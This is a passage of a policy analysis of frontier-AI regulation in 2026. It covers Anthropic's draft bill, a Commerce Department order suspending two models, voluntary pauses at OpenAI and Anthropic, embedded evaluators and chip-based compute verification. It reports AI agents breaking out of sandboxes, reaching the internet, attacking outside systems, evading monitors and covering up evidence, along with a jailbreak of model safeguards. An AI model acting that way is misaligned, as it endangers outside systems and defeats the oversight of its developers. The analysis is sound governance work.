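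The Senate may prefer something in between. Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" in September, which would let the Commerce Secretary ask a company to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Under a duty of care, as under a licence, the company has to produce the evidence, but it needn't wait for approval.

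### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic was showing members of Congress its own draft bill. Under the bill, the government could halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

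The word "imminent" excludes many serious risks. A judge could reasonably decide that nothing was imminent even if a model had a 1% chance of causing a million deaths over the next few years, an expected toll of 10,000. Mowshowitz points out that even the Hugging Face attack would not have met the threshold.

Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, who found further obstacles. Commerce would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The judge would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, but would not be similarly instructed to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. States would apparently lose their own power to suspend models. Calvin concluded that the bill would protect people from catastrophe less than existing law does.

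Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, was milder at first. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with proposing more than other frontier companies had. His main complaint was that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, especially on emergency shutdowns. He also criticised the lack of government licences for auditors, who would compete to offer companies the cheapest and least troublesome audits. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the companies could pay the auditors themselves, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

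By 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Bullock had lost patience with Anthropic. He said the draft was still the only federal bill the company had supported, and that it attempted none of the sensible things in the essay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes him as saying that all of Anthropic's past lobbying fits a company that wants to race to recursive self-improvement with as little democratic oversight as possible. He predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong laws, but said he would love to be wrong.

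Anthropic had answered the earlier criticism in October. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's June framework as a bill, and that the draft lacked some things Anthropic would like. Some ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new to put into legal language. Cimino said the damage threshold came directly from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. He defended the courts' role as a protection against abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power. Mowshowitz, who reproduces the statement, accepts that allowing a court to halt internal use is a big improvement on earlier rules. He still considers the draft unacceptable, because a mistake with frontier AI may be irreversible and the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court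 afterwards.

The draft contradicts the November essay. Lotz reports that Amodei now says a federal law should mostly set minimum requirements that states can add to, while the draft would have replaced several kinds of state law. He may have changed his mind in those six weeks, or the company may have offered what it thought a Republican Congress would accept.

Bullock's claim about all of Anthropic's past lobbying is too strong. In 2025, the company lobbied against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, even though this annoyed the White House (Albergotti, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, 2025). It also endorsed California's SB 53, and in June 2026 it urged Congress not to override state laws without a "rigorous" federal one (Miami Herald, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, 2026). But the state laws it was defending rely mostly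 on disclosure, so this record is compatible with a narrower suspicion that Anthropic readily accepts disclosure rules and resists rules that would let someone stop it.

Anthropic's political choices matter because of how much it spends on lobbying. It spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Bullock has challenged the company to support a strong bill based on Amodei's essay, and that is a fair test of its choices.

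### The case against a licensing authority

Critics have long suspected that licensing would protect the companies that already lead. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Sacks and Bullock seem to accuse Anthropic of opposite things, too much regulation and too little. Both could be right if Anthropic wanted rules expensive enough to hinder its rivals but too weak to stop its own work. However, Anthropic's framework exempts any developer that earns less than $500 million a year from AI and spends less than $1 billion on AI research, so it would be a poor way to hinder start-ups.

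Compliance costs weigh more on smaller companies, and Khan compares the requirements to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier. If a licence cost $50 million a year in staff and testing, that would be 5% of a $1 billion research budget and 0.25% of a $20 billion one. Neither amount would decide who can compete, but waiting might, since the leader can sell its approved model while the newcomer waits for review. A government could reduce the problem by paying for a company's first evaluation and reviewing newcomers promptly. A limit on the most capable models also restricts the leaders first.

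A single authority can fail by approving a dangerous model or by punishing a company that the president dislikes. Anthropic has some reason to worry about the second. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February, and even Bullock allowed that someone who took safety seriously might want weaker emergency powers for a president they didn't trust. Adding a second authority that can also refuse would make it less likely that a dangerous model is approved, but more likely that a safe one is blocked. Suppose that each authority would miss a dangerous model 20% of the time and wrongly block a safe one 10% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. If either can refuse, the dangerous model gets through only 4% of the time, but the safe one is blocked 19% of the time. This is a good trade when the danger might be irreversible, especially if a court can quickly correct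 a wrongful refusal. Anthropic's draft instead gives one department the sole right to ask for a halt.

Agencies can also be too slow. Khan counts roughly five frontier companies. If each releases a new model every four months, the government has 15 models a year to review. One team that takes 30 days per model can review about 12. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the remaining three could be released without a finished evaluation, while under strict licensing they would wait. Three teams could review all 15 even at 60 days each, so money can solve most of this problem. But a president who opposes the law can leave the posts empty. This would defeat the law if models are approved by default when the agency doesn't decide, and would let the president hold up a company if they are refused by default.

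Expertise is harder to obtain. OpenAI says the government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match. Khan replies that the government lacks access to the models, the newest methods and the companies' own talent, though she thinks it could acquire them and carry out the evaluations itself. A licensing authority has one advantage over an agency that has to justify an emergency order, because it can refuse to decide until the developer has supplied the missing information.

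The last objection is that a federal law may replace stronger state laws. Companies want a single set of rules, and Cimino compares the idea to federal control of nuclear safety. Khan warns that Congress could override state laws years before the federal agency was ready to take over. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but still thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law. According to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan's November changes would replace only the state laws that protect people less than the federal law does. If Congress insists on full replacement, it could at least keep every state law in force until the federal agency has finished its standards, hired its evaluators and reviewed a model from each major developer.

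## Controls already used in 2026

In June 2026, the Commerce Department got two frontier models switched off within a day, even without a licensing law. OpenAI and Anthropic later stopped or delayed some of their own work. The table compares the four main cases with the six parts of a control mechanism.

| Part | Commerce Department's order (June) | OpenAI's first pause (July–August) | OpenAI's second pause (September) | Anthropic's delay (November) |
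|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Foreign nationals' access to two models | Reinforcement learning on new models due for release | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Pretraining of its next model |
| Trigger | A report of a way around one model's safeguards | The attack on Hugging Face | An agent that got onto the internet during training | A decision to raise safety standards |
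| Authority | The Commerce Secretary | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Verification | Customers could see that the models were off | The company's word | The company's word | Mainly the company's word |
| Enforcement | Penalties under export law | None | None | None |
| Release condition | Negotiated during the suspension | Stronger safeguards, as judged by OpenAI | A confirmed repair and further attack tests, as judged by OpenAI | Enough progress on safety, as judged by Anthropic |

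### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5. It came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which required a licence from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement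 on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, although the order was aimed at foreigners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have worked, because the order covered a French citizen in Ohio but not an American in Paris. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, adds the difficulty that many requests come from other companies' software rather than from a logged-in person.

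The directive's legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The act lets the Commerce Department privately send a company what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American companies that export chips and chip-making equipment to China. US export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so an export control could apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco.

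Earlier letters usually restricted sales to particular buyers, but the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world. Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The power also seems poorly suited to the problem. Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a way of getting Fable 5 to find software flaws, which is quite different from weapons of mass destruction. The department may have had a better argument, but outsiders could not judge it because the government published neither the order nor its reasons.

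The letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic says officials offered only verbal evidence. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic tested the report's examples on other models. It found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. If these findings are correct, the order removed two products from the market while others with the same ability stayed on sale. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other laboratories could check it by repeating the tests.

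The secrecy also made it hard for other developers to know what might get them a similar letter. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases, since any current safeguard can be beaten in some narrow way. Just Security notes speculation that the government had singled Anthropic out, because the Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply chain risk. A published explanation would have helped to settle whether it had.

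### How the order ended

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. This is less reassuring than it may seem, because an attacker can try again. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Anthropic replies, in effect, that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also wrongly blocks ordinary programming requests more often.

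The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it let a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. There were around 100 of them, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, came back first, but only for users the government had approved. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day, after 19 days without public access.

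Anthropic had to do more than make the technical repair to get the ban on Fable 5 lifted. Engadget, citing the Financial Times, reports that Lutnick lifted it after Anthropic "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models." Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that matter for national security, a large allocation of compute for testing and research, and prompt warning of serious ways around its safeguards. These may well be good promises, but negotiating release conditions while a product is off the market gives the government a lot of leverage, and the next company can't know in advance what it will have to offer.

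The order affected very little of Anthropic's development work. It did not cover training, and American employees could keep using the two models. It directly affected research only through the foreign employees who lost access. Anthropic's other models and its rivals' models stayed on sale. As a way to stop a release, the order worked extremely fast because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled and chose to comply, but it would have done almost nothing to slow recursive self-improvement.

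Anthropic objected more to the process than to the idea of government control. In its 12 June statement, it said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

### OpenAI's first pause

When OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had compromised its research systems and attacked Hugging Face, it quickly shut down the service its training runs used to execute code, and soon restored a more restricted version. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI made this public on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which describes the pause in the past tense.

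OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says the pause did not cover all research, training or products, so it was narrower than some headlines implied. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer, while smaller runs went ahead. The largest run restarted on 28 August. If the hold began on 20 July, it lasted 39 days.

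A second trigger came on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had already defined this level in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.

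The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This was the closest any company came in 2026 to a capability limit with a trigger set in advance. OpenAI deserves credit for acting before it was certain. A White House official told Axios that the company informed the administration voluntarily, so the government had not ordered the slowdown.

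OpenAI also decided when the danger was under control. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra met the critical threshold and concluded that the new safeguards were sufficient for release. Some of the evidence came from tests in which models were given a very difficult task but could attack planted targets in the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is a big improvement, unless Astra behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested.

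OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning, and restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers. The company had set the threshold, run the tests and approved the release itself. Its decisions may all have been right, but anyone who disagreed with them had nowhere to appeal.

### Where the computing power went

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the July shutdown sharply reduced the compute going to reinforcement learning. The August restrictions applied only to Astra. In the week after 7 August, the number of chips used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the number used for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

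These figures are enough to work out the total effect. If Astra-class models had been using a share *a* of the compute, then

0.172 × (1 − *a*) = 0.85 × 0.592 × *a*,

which gives *a* ≈ 25%. The fall in Astra work would by itself have cut the total by about 15%. Because researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models, the total fell by only about 2%.

The figures cover one week and only some reinforcement-learning work. The starting point was also unusual, since most of the Astra work in the preceding weeks had been testing security improvements. Still, the pattern makes sense because chips are expensive, and researchers whose project has stopped will find other uses for them.

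Moving work to less capable models was a reasonable response if the worry was Astra's hacking ability. But if the aim was to slow the company down, the August restrictions barely did so. That would have required limiting total computing power or specifying what the freed chips could be used for. OpenAI itself suggests that debates about the pace of AI should include this question.

### The September pause and its end

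On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the limits on its internet access. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the company stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was OpenAI's second pause in three months.

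The September pause was better designed than the first in two ways. It covered the use of models as well as their training, so it restricted agents that might otherwise have helped with research. OpenAI also said at the start that it would lift the pause once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and then done more red-teaming of its systems. The company did not plan to resume training the model involved in the incident.

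The emergency stop worked badly, though. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the automatic shutdown failed to trigger and that staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after receiving an alert. In August, OpenAI had told its teams to pause any activity behind a top-priority alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert was top-priority, staff took five times as long as the rule allowed. If OpenAI can't reliably stop one run on time, it has a weak basis for larger promises about stopping.

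OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It did not announce this until 23 October. For those three weeks, people outside the company could reasonably have believed that the pause was still in force. A competitor that had paused in sympathy until OpenAI restarted would have stayed paused for that whole time unnecessarily.

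The release condition did lead to useful work. OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before restarting. It found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, though a more difficult one may have existed.

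Outside reviewers have confirmed only part of this account. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that might misbehave, reported several new vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. A review that finds faults without checking the repairs is still much better than no review, but it meant that the decision to restart relied on OpenAI's own assurances.

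During the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The restart three days later covered internal use of frontier models. If those included GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI's staff could use a model that the company considered unready for customers.

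### Anthropic's stops and its weaker promise

Anthropic also stopped some of its work over the summer and, like OpenAI's first pause, this was a response to an incident. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. A month later it said it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks.

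On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He says that no security incident or credible concern about one prompted the delay.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. It had already moved dozens, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. These moves could slow the company more than the delay does, because those people are no longer making the models more capable. Mathur also reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, or how many the company would have fixed without the delay.

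Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. On those numbers, six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival and an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. Investors did not seem worried. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% that day, though a one-day rise can have many causes.

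The six-week delay to pretraining does not affect most of Anthropic's work. The company can still apply reinforcement learning to models it has already pretrained, release them, and use them in its own research, as it was already doing with three unreleased models. New models are subject to the trial 14-day wait. The delay therefore addresses only a small part of the concern that AI is helping to build its successors.

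Anthropic's pledge not to train without guaranteed safeguards was also optional. It was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic dropped it in February. The version of the policy that took effect on 24 February relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause. Amodei says American companies are usually only months apart, so the old promise no longer applies in the situation Anthropic expects to be in.

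Kaplan had defended the change by arguing that stopping alone would help nobody. Nine months later Anthropic delayed its next model on its own, so the company evidently thinks a short unilateral stop can be worthwhile. Kaplan's February argument is stronger against a long stop, which could let a less careful rival take the lead. But a voluntary delay gives employees and the public much less to hold the company to than the open-ended promise to pause did, because Anthropic can shorten the delay without breaking its word.

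None of these stops prevented companies from releasing new models. In early November, The Tribune cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading companies had kept releasing advanced models despite the public calls to slow down. Amodei had asked for slower progress, not an end to releases, so these releases don't necessarily contradict his position. But each one pressures competitors to release their own models, which makes the next pause harder.

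In their November essay for OpenAI, Altman and Brockman write that the September pause came at "a real competitive cost", and that they increasingly make such decisions without knowing whether other companies have comparable standards. Their rivals have the same problem. Unless Anthropic had private information, it learned of OpenAI's October restart three weeks late. OpenAI now has little more than Amodei's word that Anthropic will hold off pretraining until January.

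## Checking compliance

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees the kind of access its own staff have. They could use it to check Amodei's word by finding out whether pretraining of the next model has begun, and under the terms Anthropic described, they could tell the public. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, but until it has one, outsiders can check only Anthropic in this way.

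### Evaluators inside the company

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six evaluators have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. A few things remain off limits, including customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers and the models' architecture. Anthropic fears that architectural details could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally share them when the question is important enough.

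This access should be enough to check several of the limits Amodei has proposed. To check a waiting period, an evaluator needs to know when training ended and when researchers first used the model, and the company's records should show both dates. A compute limit is slightly harder to check, because an evaluator who doesn't know the architecture may not know the number of parameters, but the hardware formula for training compute doesn't use that number.

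METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly if it considers a redaction excessive. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three tiers of access for outside assessors. Assessors in the bottom tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish freely. METR is so far the only assessor in the top tier.

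The embedded team appears to have published nothing yet. METR's heavily redacted November report came from a separate project that began well before the placement, according to McCandlish's post in ETV Bharat. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the redactions covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help outsiders judge whether the acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who reads the report to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. An outside check should settle questions like whether Anthropic crossed that threshold, but the public can't see the evidence.

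The embedded team's terms look better, but nobody has tested them on a subject this sensitive. Clubic reports that Anthropic regards details about training and computing power as trade secrets. If the redaction categories cover the causes of the speed-up, the new arrangement will have the same weakness as the old one.

METR's independence has limits too. It takes no payment for its evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research* page. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says donations fund METR. METR also keeps the embedded team's work from its other researchers who collaborate with Anthropic. However, METR exists to evaluate frontier models, so it needs companies to keep giving it access, and Anthropic's commitment is voluntary. The federal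 law that Amodei proposes would make embedded evaluators much harder to remove, especially if it also stopped companies from choosing their own.

Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, turns the comparison against the company. Banks get whole teams of resident examiners with decades of experience to draw on, he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, whereas "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose a company has 2,000 research projects and the evaluators can examine 60 of them closely, or 3%. If one project breaks the rules, a random selection will include it 3% of the time. If 20 projects do, the chance of finding at least one is

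1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%.

Six people could therefore confirm that a company has delayed a huge training run, because hundreds of employees would know about it, but the six could easily miss a small team. Tips from staff would make them more likely to find it.

Evaluators also depend on records that AI agents may be able to alter. On 6 October, METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said companies should protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as other critical security systems. Companies also have some reason to restrict what evaluators can take out of the building, because METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys, which gave access to public models.

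Reviewing a company's documents is cheaper than embedding people, but it reveals less. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, from May 2026, assessed part of a risk report that Anthropic had published in February. That part relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work, but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. A reviewer working mainly from documents can spot flawed reasoning much more easily than false figures.

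### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

A government that suspects a foreign rival can't rely on the rival to invite evaluators in, but it can start by checking the hardware. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose tracking AI chips instead of searching for hidden data centres, because few companies make the chips and many small sites may be able to train a model together. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

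A registry would give every advanced chip a unique identity and record who holds it from manufacture to destruction. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres, so officials could register new chips at the source. Owners would declare their data centres, and inspectors would visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. This would need permission but no new technology. Ansari considers physical inspection ready to use, though it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous.

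Chips sold before the registry began are harder to find, and they could matter even if they were a small share of the world's total. Ten thousand missing H100s at 40% utilisation would reach the EU's threshold in 29 days.

Power use offers a rough check on what owners declare. A large training run draws a lot of electricity steadily for weeks, and infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared site. But power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would raise false alarms. They are also little use for detecting small runs. Training BLOOM, a language model from 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, roughly as much as 115 American homes.

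When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company can help check compliance. To bill customers, it already records how many chips each one uses, for how long and with what network traffic. A law could require it to verify who its customers are, as banks must, and to warn a regulator when a customer's total chip-hours approach a limit. It could do this without reading the customer's data or code. A customer might split the work among several providers, so the providers would have to share information. These checks don't cover a developer that owns its data centres.

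A trusted server could also check a chip's location by sending it a request that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer unless somebody extracts the chip's secret key and answers from somewhere closer to the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

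In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks for advanced chips sold abroad. By that December, Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location from signal delays. A smuggler would not install it, so it is much more useful to an honest owner who wants to prove where the chips are. Location checks also don't show what a chip is computing.

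### Telling what the chips are doing

Software can often recognise AI training from the outside. Ansari reports that classifiers identified it with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using signs such as power consumption, network traffic and how heavily the chips were used. But these tests took place in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an owner who deliberately disguises the training.

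Even without disguise, a classifier that is 95% accurate will raise mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs, ten of which are illegal training runs, and the classifier correctly labels 95% of both the legal and the illegal jobs. It will flag nine or ten of the illegal runs along with about 500 legal jobs, so only about 2% of its alarms will be real. An inspector could use these alarms to decide where to look, but not as proof of a violation. Reinforcement learning may be even harder to recognise, because it looks much like serving customers.

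Scher and Thiergart describe a stricter method called compute accounting. The owner records everything the chips did, and the inspector checks the record to confirm that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. At 40% utilisation, the example cluster of 100,000 chips performs about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the inspector has to account for 99.2% of the cluster's time, and to rule out one of 10²⁴ FLOP, 99.92%.

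An inspector could check the record by repeating some of the work. The developer would save snapshots of the model during training, and the inspector would rerun the computation between two snapshots to see whether it produced the second one. If 5% of the stretches between snapshots were false, rerunning 60 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one, so the inspector would need to repeat only a small part of a long run. But researchers have not yet shown that such a protocol is secure against a clever cheat. The rerun also has to take place in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

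They are more optimistic about limiting the connections between chips. During training, chips have to exchange huge numbers of parameter updates, while a model that answers questions sends out only text. A group of 128 chips could keep fast internal connections but have a slow connection to everything else. It could serve customers efficiently without contributing much to a larger training run. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to read any code.

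Developers are adapting training methods to slow connections, which weakens this safeguard. Ansari notes that start-ups have already pretrained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Even a single group of 128 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months, so slow connections alone could not enforce a limit that low.

### Meters and guarantee processors

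A chip that counted its own operations and reported the total would spare inspectors much of this work. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track FLOP, memory use and traffic with other chips. Adapting them would be the cheapest way to build a meter. But Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's control software, so they are poor protection against cheating.

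A stronger design would build thousands of tiny security blocks into each chip. Each block would hold a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the block would disable an essential part of the chip's circuitry until a regulator sends a new digitally signed licence. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand would take fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks this transistor budget may be too tight once the blocks include defences against physical attack.

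The most ambitious design puts a separate "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip, inside a sealed case. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor. It could count operations, record which data a developer used and prove that certain operations did not take place. If somebody opened the case, the processor would erase its secret keys or permanently disable the chip. One case is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but an attacker who defeats it gets past all of the design's protection. Nobody has published measurements of how much the extra processor would slow the chip.

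In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought one version of the guarantee processor could be ready in less than two years and then added to existing chips. Ansari reported in April 2026 that nobody had manufactured either design or tested it against physical attack.

His taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms, of which seven monitor activity, six verify claims and seven enforce rules. He rates each on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that a working prototype or product exists, and "near-term" means that engineers could build the mechanism without fundamental research. "Requires R&D" applies to plausible ideas without a working prototype, and "speculative" to concepts with no clear way to build them. He based the ratings on his own reading of published work, not on a survey of experts.

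| Mechanism | What it could show | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | How many chips are at a site | Currently deployable |
| Power monitoring | That a large site is working hard | Currently deployable for rough detection |
| Workload classification | Whether a job looks like AI training | Currently deployable with a cooperative owner, near-term against evasion |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Who is renting the chips | Near-term |
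| Chip registry | Who holds each chip | Near-term |
| Location from signal delays | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software |
| On-chip meter | How many operations a chip has performed | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training | How a developer produced a model | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processor | The compute, data and methods behind a run | Requires R&D |
| Joint control by cryptographic keys | That every party approved a run | Speculative |

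Ansari's main finding is that an international treaty most needs the mechanisms that are furthest from ready. A national regulator can manage with cloud records, customer checks and its legal powers, but governments that don't trust each other need meters, proofs and off-switches that work without anyone's goodwill. The finding holds for the high-tech methods, but his list of what a treaty needs also includes physical inspection and controls on chip-making equipment, which governments already know how to use. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors with enough access can often substitute for missing technology. An early treaty may therefore depend mainly on whether governments will admit foreign inspectors to their most valuable data centres.

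Ansari adopts an earlier estimate that on-chip mechanisms will take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it will take another 4 years before enough chips contain them. Counting from the date of his paper, enough chips would have them by late 2031 at the earliest, or by 2034 if development takes the full four years. He thinks chip manufacturing could spread to enough countries to make such mechanisms unenforceable by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. Any limit meant to take effect within the 6 to 12 months that Amodei is worried about will therefore have to rely on people and inspections.

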